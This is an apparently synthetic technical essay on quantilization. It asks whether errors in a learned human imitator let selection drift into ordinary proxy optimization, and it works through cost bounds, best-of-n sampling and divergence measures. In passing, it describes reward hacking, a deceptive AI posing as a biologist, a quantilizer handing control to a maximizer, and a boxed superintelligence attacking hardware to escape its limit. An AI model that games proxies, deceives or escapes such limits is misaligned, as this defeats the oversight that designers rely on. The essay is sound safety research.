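# Whether errors in a learned imitator turn quantilization into ordinary optimization

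## How quantilization works and why it needs a trusted human distribution

Quantilization is a way for an AI agent to choose actions without optimizing as hard as it can. The agent ranks the actions a trusted source might take by a score, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks at random from those. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described the method in 2015 and presented it in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". The trusted source is usually a human. Since nobody knows the probability that a human would take each possible action, a machine-learning model trained to imitate humans has to stand in. One objection is that an agent picking high-scoring samples from a flawed imitator may mostly be selecting the imitator's errors, in which case quantilization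 would amount to ordinary optimization. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what quantilization guarantees and which distribution the guarantee is relative to.

### The trouble with maximizing

The standard idealized agent in AI is an expected utility maximizer, which takes the action with the highest average score under its utility function. This goes wrong when the utility function leaves out something the designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, describes a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists milder failures that have already happened: a game-playing agent that drove its boat in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers, bred for speed, that grew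 large legs and fell over.

The score used to rank actions, called the proxy utility U, only approximates what the designers want. U is too high for some actions and too low for others, and the action with the highest U is disproportionately likely to be one where U is too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value.

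An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little proxy error it takes to mislead a maximizer. A model gives output A, B or C with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy weights true acceptability at 60% and an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance at 40%, which gives scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, the two outputs the model usually gives, but a maximizer always returns C, the worst of the three, because it has the highest proxy score.

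### The definition

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, written γ (gamma), which gives a probability to every action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It sorts the actions by U and works down from the top until their probabilities under γ add up to q. Then it draws one action from that set, in proportion to γ. Written out, the probability Q(a) that a q-quantilizer takes action a is

- γ(a)/q, if a lies above the cutoff;
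- whatever probability remains, if a is the action on which the cutoff falls;
- zero, if a lies below it.

With q = 1, the agent samples from the base distribution γ. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer that takes the best-scoring action to which γ gives any probability.

With q = 0.1 and the model's own probabilities as the base, a quantilizer chooses among the same three outputs as follows. C has the highest proxy score, so it is included first and contributes 0.02 of the 0.1. A contributes the other 0.08, and B is excluded. Dividing by 0.1 gives C a probability of 20% and A a probability of 80%. The table shows the results for other values of q. Its last column adds to the original example the assumption that C does 100 units of harm that the proxy omits and the other outputs do none.

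| q | A | B | C | Average acceptability | Average hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.02 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 100 |

As selection gets stronger, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 and then falls. Hidden harm increases throughout, and by q = 0.02 the quantilizer has become the maximizer. That threshold is the base probability of C, which a designer would not normally know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls quantilization risky for this reason. Stronger selection seems to improve performance while adding risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

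### The cost bound

Taylor's guarantee is about the hidden cost c(a), the harm of action a that the proxy leaves out. The true value of an action is then U(a) − c(a). Nobody needs to know c for the guarantee to hold, provided it is never negative. The proof takes three lines:

1. By the definition above, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
2. Because c(a) is zero or more, Q(a)·c(a) ≤ γ(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all actions, the average hidden cost under Q is at most 1/q times the average hidden cost under γ.

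The first line limits a density ratio, which is the probability of an action under one distribution divided by its probability under another. When q = 0.1, the probability of output C rises from 2% to 20%, a density ratio of 10. The average harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that from its base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most a hundred times. The last column of the table reaches this ceiling (2 becomes 4, then 20, then 100) because all the harm comes from the top-ranked action. This means no one can tighten the bound without knowing more about c.

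The bound depends on c never being negative. If ordinary human actions have large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits, the two roughly cancel, but a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. MIRI lists a problem of this kind among the weaknesses Taylor found, along with poor behaviour when the agent quantilizes repeatedly, since the bound covers one draw and the factors can compound. Carey showed that if no action has a hidden benefit larger than some number b, a guarantee still holds, weakened by b(1 − q)/q. If hidden benefits have no ceiling, quantilization has no guarantee.

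Taylor argues that, among the many ways to optimize less hard, quantilizing is the best policy for a designer who knows only that c is never negative and that its average under γ is at most k. For any policy P, the worst case puts all the cost on the single action where P(a)/γ(a) is largest. If c equals k/γ(a) on that action and zero elsewhere, its average under γ is k, and its average under P is k times the density ratio. A policy's average cost is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the base's, whatever c turns out to be, only if P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. The quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score under that cap by giving the top-scoring action all the probability the cap permits, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out.

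The cap is zero for an action that the base never takes. Carey points out that a policy that gives such an action any probability can lose without limit, and that this applies to some published methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation. The argument assumes the worst about c. Designers who knew more about which actions are harmful could presumably do better than quantilize, but they lack this knowledge in the cases that motivate the method.

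### Best-of-n, the practical version

No one can sort every possible paragraph or plan by score, but a developer can easily draw n samples from the base distribution and keep the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-n sampling, is widely used with language models and behaves roughly like a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Best-of-n also has nearly the same guarantee as quantilization. It can return action a only if a is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n·γ(a). The density ratio relative to the base distribution is therefore at most n, so the average hidden cost is at most n times that of the base. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same bound on the density ratio in its analysis. In the three-output example, best-of-10 returns C 18% of the time, compared with 20% for the 0.1-quantilizer.

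A 0.1-quantilizer always returns something from the top tenth, but best-of-10 sampling misses the top tenth on all ten draws with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Sriraman and Block approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/M much more closely by drawing a large number N of samples and choosing at random among the top N/M. They show that this sampler's total variation distance from the exact quantilizer is at most 1/N. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome. For example, it is 0.4 between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

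Much of the literature measures selection with KL divergence instead. KL(P‖R) is the average, over actions drawn from P, of the logarithm of P(a)/R(a). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The value depends on the order of the arguments. For the same two coins, KL(biased‖fair) is 0.37 nats and KL(fair‖biased) is 0.51 nats.

When no single action carries much probability, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. For best-of-n, papers commonly gave the exact divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which scores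 higher. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples.

The cost bound depends on the density ratio, which can be large even when the KL divergence is small. For example, an action whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand becomes a thousand times likelier, but adds only 0.007 nats to the KL divergence. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an online post, shows that an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the logarithm of the largest density ratio is a quantilizer. An agent with a KL penalty instead multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the score, which sets no fixed limit on how much likelier an action can become. Sriraman and Block also arrived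 at the quantilizer. They penalized only the part of the density ratio above a limit M, and found that the best policy is to sample from the top 1/M of the base distribution. The two lines of work had different aims but reached the same rule, which is some evidence that the rule is a natural one.

Experiments with best-of-n show the pattern in the table on a larger scale. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran it with a learned scoring model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As the number of samples grew, the score kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall. Both papers trace the decline to errors in the scoring model. Errors in the base distribution are a separate problem, and they affect how useful the 1/q bound is.

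### Why the base is human

The bound limits hidden cost to 1/q times the base's hidden cost, so it is only as good as the base. The proof holds for any base distribution γ, even a uniform distribution over all possible computer programs, but the bound would offer little reassurance there. A human base is more reassuring because humans have a track record. If trusted operators cause a catastrophe in one decision out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on them causes one in at most one decision out of ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked it.

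*When to use quantilization*, another online post, adds that people who write a utility function may forget to penalize some failures but probably won't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the harms missing from U will tend to be rare in human behaviour, as the bound requires. In MIRI's example, a system told to cure cancer might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. An imperfect utility function could rate this highly, but humans would almost never do it, so a quantilizer with a human base would be unlikely to do it either.

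No one has γ itself, only records of human actions, which are samples from it. γ would have to assign a probability to every plan a person might come up with, including plans no one has ever come up with. It is also not obvious what γ should be. A perfect predictor with full information about one person at one moment might put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving nothing to select from. To be useful, γ has to reflect some variation, such as the different ideas that might have occurred to the person or the differences among a group of people.

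Carey built quantilizers from samples of recorded human play: 901 attempts at driving an underpowered car out of a valley, 3,835 at making a simulated robot hop, and 380 games of video pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by a deliberately flawed proxy and trained neural networks to imitate the top-ranked fraction. On the true objective, these quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three games, but they substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. Carey also names two sources of error that the theorems do not cover. The agent is trained on samples instead of having access to the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer.

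The procedure is simpler for language models. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on how one might build a quantilizer in practice, acknowledges that no one knows how to write down a trusted distribution. It proposes training a generative model on human actions, sampling from it about 1/q times, and returning the best sample.

### What an imitator learns

Developers usually train an imitator, written γ̂ (gamma-hat), by maximum likelihood. They collect human actions and adjust the model to make those actions as probable as possible, which means maximizing the sum of log γ̂(a) over the recorded actions. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, and language models learn to predict human text in the same way.

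With enough data, the average of log γ̂(a) over the records approaches its average over γ. That average equals a constant, which depends only on the humans, minus KL(γ‖γ̂). Maximizing likelihood is therefore the same as minimizing KL(γ‖γ̂), as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) explains. This divergence averages over what humans do. Training does not directly reduce the reverse divergence, KL(γ̂‖γ), which averages over what the imitator does.

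How far apart can they be? Suppose humans take some action x once in a billion decisions. The imitator gives x a probability of 1% and shrinks everything else by 1% to make room. Then:

- KL(γ‖γ̂), which training minimizes, is 0.01 nats;
- KL(γ̂‖γ) is 0.15 nats, and would be infinite if humans never took x at all;
- the total variation distance is 0.01;
- the density ratio γ̂(x)/γ(x) is ten million.

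A training set of a million human actions would almost certainly not contain x. The only sign of the error would be that the model assigned every recorded action a probability 1% too low, which is hard to distinguish from a trained model's ordinary imperfection.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, make the same point about cloning, whose objective has "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". In their example, a racing driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. An imitator that can represent only one bell curve of steering angles centres it between the two and drives into the obstacle. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) warns that such a learner may have to put most of its probability where there are no expert observations.

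These failures occur because the model is too rigid. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to match γ exactly would bring both divergences to zero. Modern language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, and their more likely problem seems to be small, scattered errors like the one on x.

Training on KL(γ̂‖γ) instead would penalize those errors heavily, but it requires the human probability of each action the imitator proposes, which nobody has. Ke and colleagues estimate it indirectly, either by training a second network to tell human behaviour from the imitator's or by asking an expert about the situations the imitator gets into. Most imitators, including language models, learn by maximum likelihood. A quantilizer built on one caps Q(a)/γ̂(a) at 1/q. Bounding Q(a)/γ(a), the ratio to the human distribution, would also require a cap on γ̂(a)/γ(a), which maximum likelihood does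 not provide.

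## The argument that selecting from an imitator is just proxy optimization

A quantilizer built on a learned imitator draws from the top fraction q of γ̂ instead of the top fraction of γ. The case that this amounts to ordinary optimization has five premises:

1. The bound on hidden cost is relative to whatever base distribution the quantilizer selects from.
2. The base in use is the imitator γ̂, not the true human distribution γ.
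3. γ̂ gives some probability to harmful actions that the trusted humans would not take.
4. Some of those actions score highly on the proxy utility U.
5. Selecting for a high score raises their share.

If all five hold, the argument runs, the system is optimizing a flawed score against a flawed model, which is what a maximizer does.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* comes close to making this argument. It warns that stronger selection from a generative model picks rarer outputs, which are more likely to be non-human, such as the work of a deceptive AI posing as a very capable and well-meaning biologist. But it draws a milder conclusion, that quantilizing adds little to a generative model because it adds as much danger as power.

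"Just proxy optimization" can mean that the safety bound no longer refers to what humans would do (loss of the human guarantee), or that the system behaves roughly like an unrestrained maximizer of U (equivalence to maximization). The second claim is much stronger, and the five premises do not establish it.

### The premises one by one

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because it restates the theorem. In Carey's version, the designer assumes that the average hidden cost of the demonstrators' actions is at most some number k. The reasoning is that a good teacher will demonstrate anything left out of the instructions. If the base is an imitator, however, k has to bound the average hidden cost of the imitator's actions. No teacher performed those actions, so trusting the teachers does not settle how large k must be.

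Premise 2 describes how people propose to build quantilizers. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* relays a suggestion that the base could be a trained estimate of what a human would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes prompting a language model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but concedes that the model might continue with someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, refers to "human-like actions" and calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

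A designer could avoid premise 2 by choosing a base distribution that doesn't model humans. One suggestion is to weight each action by how little it would change the agent's ability to achieve other goals. That removes the imitator and its errors, but the designer would have to trust this measure of impact instead of the human track record.

Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent what premise 3 describes, because it barely penalizes an imitator for giving probability to actions that humans never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a reason to expect the problem even from an ideal learner. They study agents that learn to earn reward while a KL penalty holds them close to an imitator, a method they call closely related to quantilization. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the imitator's data does not show what the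 human would do. A well-calibrated imitator must therefore give non-negligible probability to many actions the human would never take, and the agent can exploit those errors.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thinks the larger problem is unsafe training data. A language model learns from many writers whom a designer would not trust, and it may reproduce their harmful behaviour accurately. This also counts as imitator error if the standard is how trusted humans behave.

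Premise 3 would fail if the imitator made only harmless errors. A thought experiment gives some hope of this. People doing their best to help a group of aliens would get much of the alien culture wrong, but there may be few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and the helpers could probably recognize most of them in advance. However, the helpers are trying to avoid catastrophe. A model trained only to predict would have that aim only if it had picked it up from the people it imitates, and even then it may lack the aim in exactly the situations where its predictions are poor.

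*When to use quantilization* can be used to support premise 4. If designers seldom overlook the mistakes they often make themselves, they are most likely to overlook mistakes that no human makes, and U will contain no penalty for those. But an output can escape a penalty and still score low. Many of an imitator's errors are presumably garbled or pointless outputs, which a reasonable proxy ranks near the bottom. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 discards the worst-scoring tenth of the base's outputs, so if such errors make up less than a tenth, it removes all of them, and selection makes the system safer than plain imitation. How far premise 4 can be relied on therefore depends on the particular imitator and proxy.

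Premise 5 follows from the definition, provided the quantilizer selects among the imitator's own samples. Carey's experiments avoided this by ranking the human recordings before training a network on them. The network still made errors, but no step selected the errors that scored well.

The drawback is that this needs a lot of data. At q = 0.01, Carey's 380 pinball games would leave three or four to learn from. The results also won't be much better than the best recorded human attempt, whereas a generative model can propose plans that nobody has recorded.

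Another commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a variant for data sets that include a score for each episode. A generative model is trained on actions and scores together, then used to sample an action typical of the top 5% of scores seen so far. To exceed the scores in the human data, the commenter would add the model's own outputs to the data, so that the top 5% rises over time. This lets selection act on the model's errors again, because high-scoring errors enter the data from which the model learns which actions score well.

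### What follows from the premises

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the human guarantee is lost. In the earlier example, humans take a certain action x once in a billion decisions, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Suppose x does a million units of harm and no other action does any. The humans' average harm is 0.001, so a 0.01-quantilizer based on them would average at most 0.1, while the imitator itself averages 10,000.

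That figure is the cost of plain sampling from γ̂, with no selection (q = 1), and it is already ten million times the human average. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point: an agent that copies the imitator exactly can have an infinite KL divergence from the human. So the guarantee is lost when the imitator replaces the human, before anything is ranked. Anyone who objects to quantilizers on this ground alone should object equally to plain imitation.

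A system without the guarantee may still be safe, for instance if x scores so badly that the quantilizer always discards it, but the designer has lost the reason for confidence. If a quantilizer keeps the top millionth of whole plans from a true human base, any side effect it deliberately selects must be one that a human had at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing, which plausibly rules out the worst outcomes. With an imitator as the base, the designer would need to believe that the model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of proposing something terrible, and few people would say that of a learned model without strong evidence.

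Let x now be the action with the highest proxy score, which a maximizer always takes. The claim that a quantilizer behaves like the maximizer needs the additional premise that the imitator gives x a probability of roughly q or more. Output C met this condition in the three-output example once q fell to 0.02.

With q = 0.01 and an imitator that gives x a probability of 1%, the quantilizer and the maximizer are identical because both always take x. If a better imitator gives x a probability of one in a million, the 0.01-quantilizer takes x about once in ten thousand decisions. That is still a thousand times as often as the human-based bound allows, so the guarantee fails, but it is far less often than the maximizer, which takes x every time.

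Best-of-n sampling has a similar but gradual threshold. If the imitator gives x probability 1/n, best-of-n returns x about 63% of the time when n is large.

The action a maximizer picks may be one of thousands of wordings of the same plan. So q should be compared with the total probability of all the top-scoring actions that are bad in the same way, which can be far larger than the probability of any one of them.

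A quantilizer that used the true human distribution as its base would become a maximizer only if q fell to one in a billion. The imitator's error raises that threshold to one in a hundred, a value of q that a designer might well choose.

A quantilizer and a maximizer treat near-ties above the threshold differently. Suppose a sound plan and a harmful error are the only actions in the top 1%, and the imitator gives the plan a probability of 0.9% and the error 0.1%. A 0.01-quantilizer carries out the plan nine times out of ten. A maximizer takes whichever scores higher, even if the difference is negligible. The error's probability does rise under quantilization, as in premise 5, from 0.1% to 10%, but the plan's probability rises by the same factor.

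One kind of error would make quantilization more literally equivalent to optimization. A common objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach any target. MIRI answers that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. That may well be true of trusted humans, but it might not be true of an imitator, and the action would score very highly on U. If γ̂ gave it a probability of q or more, and it outscored every other action, the quantilizer would hand over control every time. Even at a hundredth of q, it would do so in 1% of decisions, and a single handover might be enough to defeat the purpose of quantilizing.

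### Deserved and undeserved high scores

Whether an error matters depends on why it scores well. Suppose an agent trades shares, and U is the profit it makes in a year. The table sorts its high-scoring actions by whether a trusted human trader might take them and whether they deserve their scores. An action deserves its score if the designers would still be pleased with it if they knew everything about it.

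| | The high score is deserved | The high score is undeserved |
|---|---|---|
| **A trusted trader might do it** | Buy shares in a sound company that the market undervalues | Sell insurance against a market crash, which brings in steady income until a crash ruins the fund |
| **A trusted trader would not do it** | Trade on a faint pattern across thousands of prices that no person would notice | Flood the exchange with false orders, cause a crash and profit from it |

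With the true human distribution as the base, the bottom row has almost no probability. The remaining undeserved scores go to actions that real traders sometimes take, such as selling crash insurance, and the 1/q bound was designed to limit these. If trusted traders sell crash insurance in one decision out of a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one out of ten. That is much worse than the humans, but the designer can calculate the bound in advance and choose a larger q.

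Imitation error puts probability on actions in the bottom row. Some of these are welcome, since people want AI systems to do things like trade on a pattern that no person would notice. The false orders are an exploitable error, and quantilization was supposed to keep out actions of that kind. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives an example of each kind of undeserved score. In the first, a simulated biologist might invent something valuable that also makes engineered pandemics easier, which the essay describes as a general hazard of giving humans more capability. The second is a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, which has no counterpart among trusted humans.

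All four cases score well on the proxy, so the score cannot distinguish them. If a designer sees a very profitable trade that no human would have made, they do not know whether the agent has found a pattern or is manipulating the market. Discarding everything unfamiliar would be safe, but it would also discard the useful discoveries.

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives an example of another way an imperfect imitator causes trouble. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot solve them the way the human does, so it usually fails when it imitates the human. A quantilizer based on this imitator needs very strong selection to succeed. If the imitator fills in the grid correctly once in a million attempts, q has to be about a millionth for the quantilizer to succeed reliably. This is harmless in Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished grid and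 a correct one deserves its score. But when U is only a proxy, shrinking q that far to make up for a weak imitator also allows every high-scoring error to become a million times more likely.

### A dilemma about prediction

In a 2019 online discussion of quantilizers, a commenter raised an early form of this worry by asking where the base distribution would come from. The commenter argued that a near-perfect predictor of the human would leave almost nothing to select from, while a less accurate model would have a wider spread that reflected the properties of the learning algorithm more than those of the human. The commenter considered having the human act unpredictably on purpose, but doubted that people would know how to.

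The respondent said they had no great answer but offered a partial one. They reasoned that people pass over most plans because those plans never come to mind, so one could vary the starting conditions and collect the actions that a very good model predicts under each. When someone is choosing from a list, the options might be reordered or presented differently. In a physical setting, the person might be slightly warmer or colder, or have just thought of a random word. The respondent conceded that each of these variations can backfire. For example, changing the room's temperature makes a decision about whether to wear a jacket worse. They suggested choosing different variations for different domains.

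This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a perfect predictor. The resulting spread comes from the human, because each action is what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances. The answer helps less with an imperfect predictor. Nobody has records of the same person facing the same choice with the list in another order, so the model has to extrapolate from other people and other choices, which is where imitator errors are most likely. In the dilemma, too little spread makes a quantilizer useless but leaves it about as safe as the human. Spread that comes from the algorithm can make it unsafe, but only if some of the spurious actions are both harmful and high-scoring.

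### Quantilizers as optimizers with few bits

A separate argument also calls quantilizers equivalent to optimizers, for reasons that have nothing to do with imitation error. It was put forward in a 2021 blog post, which claims that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose whole strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. The proof has two halves:

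- *The quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer.* Take the best strategy that n bits can describe. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, this strategy has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q set to that probability then returns either this strategy or something that scores as well.
- *The limited optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer.* Use a fixed pseudo-random generator to produce a long list of strategies sampled from the base. About one in every 1/q of them is in the top fraction q, so the first such strategy will probably appear within a few multiples of 1/q entries. Its position on the list takes only about log₂(1/q) bits to write down, and an optimizer allowed that many bits can point to it.

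The blog post concludes that quantilizers are a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory.

A commenter replies that the base can be anything. If it were random motor commands, a coffee-making robot would mostly twitch, and q would have to be minuscule for the robot to do anything useful. But if people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee successfully about half the time, a quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of their attempts will do better than they do. In the post's terms, this is a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for an imitation of a human. An agent that can only pick one of four human attempts at making coffee is not very alarming. The commenter adds that the two descriptions suggest different machinery, and that a real superintelligence confined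 to two bits might try to get around the limit by attacking the hardware.

The reply seems right to me​ as far as it goes, and it separates this claim from equivalence to maximization.

The limited-optimizer result holds even for a perfect human base, provided the optimizer uses its bits to select among samples from that base. The danger then depends on which samples are available, and an imitator's errors add some that no human would have produced.

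The first half of the proof requires a distribution that favours short descriptions, so it does not carry over to a human base. People do not act on a strategy just because a short program describes it, so a true human distribution may give the best n-bit strategy a probability far below 2⁻ⁿ. An imitator that is uncertain what the human would do may give it considerably more. Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations, and that strategies for earning nearly the maximum reward are simple in this sense.

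## Which imitator errors selection can exploit, and how much they matter

Every learned imitator makes errors, but selection makes only some of them more common. Take the share-trading agent again, whose proxy U is its profit over a year, and suppose its imitator departs from trusted human traders in the following ways:

- It sometimes orders 1,013 shares where a person would have ordered 1,000. This is an imitator error, but a harmless one.
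- It sometimes copies a client's private details into the notes on an order. This harms the client without affecting the profit, so the error is harmful but unrelated to the score.
- It sometimes floods the exchange with false orders. This is harmful and very profitable, so it is an exploitable error.

Ranking by profit leaves the leaks about as common as in the imitator's unselected output, so they are a reason to improve the imitator but not to prefer plain imitation to quantilizing. The false orders are a reason to prefer plain imitation, because they become more common as q shrinks.

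The same error can be exploitable under one proxy and not under another. If U subtracted the fines for market manipulation, the false orders might score badly. The quantilizer would then discard them, even though the imitator had not improved.

### How selection changes the share of errors

Let ε be the total probability that the imitator gives to a set of harmful errors, and let h be the fraction of that probability that lies above the quantilizer's cutoff. The selected actions have a total probability of q under the imitator, and the errors among them have hε. Errors therefore make up hε/q of what the quantilizer does. The works discussed so far do not give this formula, but it follows directly from the definition of a quantilizer. The link between error and score determines h:

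- If errors score no better or worse than other actions, h equals q and the share of errors is ε, the same as in plain sampling.
- If errors outrank everything else, h is 1 until they fill the whole selection. Their share is min(1, ε/q).
- If every error falls below the cutoff, h is 0 and the quantilizer never makes one.

If errors outrank everything else, best-of-n selects an error whenever at least one of the n draws is an error. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to nε when nε is small.

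Suppose an imitator gives ordinary acts a probability of 0.899, good acts 0.1 and a harmful error 0.001. Their proxy scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the error does 50 units of hidden harm. The last column of the table is the average score minus the average harm.

| q | Ordinary acts | Good acts | Harmful error | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.05 |
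| 0.5 | 79.8% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 2.01 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 2.10 | −2.90 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | −47 |

As q falls from 1 to about 0.1, good acts replace ordinary ones and the true value rises. By q = 0.101 no ordinary acts are left, so lowering q further only replaces good acts with the error. All of the remaining increase in the average score, from 2.01 to 3, comes from the error.

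Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point past which more selection brings no gain in true reward. In this example, the threshold is q = 0.101 for any hidden harm between 1 and 102 units. If the error does more than 102 units of harm, even the mildest selection lowers the true value, so plain sampling is best.

Best-of-n behaves similarly. It returns the error 1% of the time with 10 samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

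If errors outrank everything else and q is smaller than ε, the quantilizer selects only errors. Suppose ε is 0.001, spread evenly over 1,000 errors with slightly different scores, so that each has a probability of one in a million. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks at random from all 1,000. At q = 0.0001, it picks at random from the 100 that score highest, as a 0.1-quantilizer over the errors alone would. In general, the system is a (q/ε)-quantilizer over the errors alone.

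The human guarantee is then lost completely, but the quantilizer is still not equivalent to a maximizer. Suppose only the top-scoring error of the 1,000 is catastrophic. A maximizer makes that error every time, while the 0.001-quantilizer makes it once in a thousand decisions. A weak form of Taylor's cost bound also still holds, since the average harm is at most ε/q times that of a randomly chosen error. However, there is no human track record for such errors.

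### When harmful errors score well

The link between error and score may be strong partly because many of an imitator's errors are unusual outputs. Developers usually train a scoring model on typical outputs, so its mistakes tend to be largest on unusual ones. Huang and colleagues show that part of the loss in best-of-N, which comes from outputs that are improbable under the base distribution, is at most proportional to √(N × the scoring model's mean squared error). Suppose the scoring model overrates outputs with a total probability of 0.001 by one point and is exact on the rest. Its mean squared error is then 0.001, so the square root is 0.1 at N = 10 and 1 at N = 1,000, which is the full size of the mistake. They also prove that the loss grows at this rate in some cases, though not all.

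A scoring rule can also reward errors directly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular language-model tests they examined give no credit for answering "I don't know". Under such a rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A proxy that scored answers this way would favour confident falsehoods.

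Selection can make errors more common even when the proxy doesn't rank them above correct answers. Suppose an imitator answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 20% of the time and with "I don't know" the other 50%. The proxy rewards all specific answers equally, whether right or wrong. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 discards every "I don't know", so the share of wrong answers doubles to 40%. Shrinking q further leaves that share unchanged, because right and wrong answers tie, whereas the worst-case formula ε/q keeps rising.

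Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% confident. This weakens the link between error and score without changing the imitator. But it requires a grader that knows the right answer, and designers often use a proxy because they don't have one.

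### What training accuracy guarantees

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by training the imitator well. How much this helps depends on what "well" means.

The most useful property would be a cap M on how much the imitator overstates the probability of any harmful action, so that γ̂(a) ≤ Mγ(a) for every harmful action a. A quantilizer built on the imitator satisfies Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q, so for these actions Q(a) ≤ Mγ(a)/q. By the same proof as before, the average hidden cost is at most M/q times the human average. With M = 2 and q = 0.01, the limit is 200 times the human average instead of 100. The designer could restore the original limit by choosing q = 0.02.

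No finite M exists if the imitator gives any probability to a harmful action that humans never take. Most language models give some probability to every possible string. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that any such model must produce falsehoods with some positive probability. For the same reason, as q approaches zero, a quantilizer built on such a model approaches a maximizer over all possible text, including text that no human would write.

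Cohen and colleagues describe a "pessimistic" imitator that comes close to M = 1. They prove that, with a suitable setting, a KL penalty towards this imitator restrains an agent at least as strongly as a penalty towards the trusted human. However, the system has to keep asking the human for help.

Maximum likelihood training controls something weaker, the average divergence KL(γ‖γ̂), written κ (kappa) from here on. The quantilization literature discussed so far derives no limit on errors from κ, but one follows in a few steps:

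1. Let p be the total probability that the imitator gives to actions humans never take. The actions humans do take share the remaining 1 − p.
2. The smallest possible divergence arises when the imitator shrinks every human action by the same factor, 1 − p. In that case the divergence is −log(1 − p), so κ is at least −log(1 − p).
3. Rearranging gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−κ).
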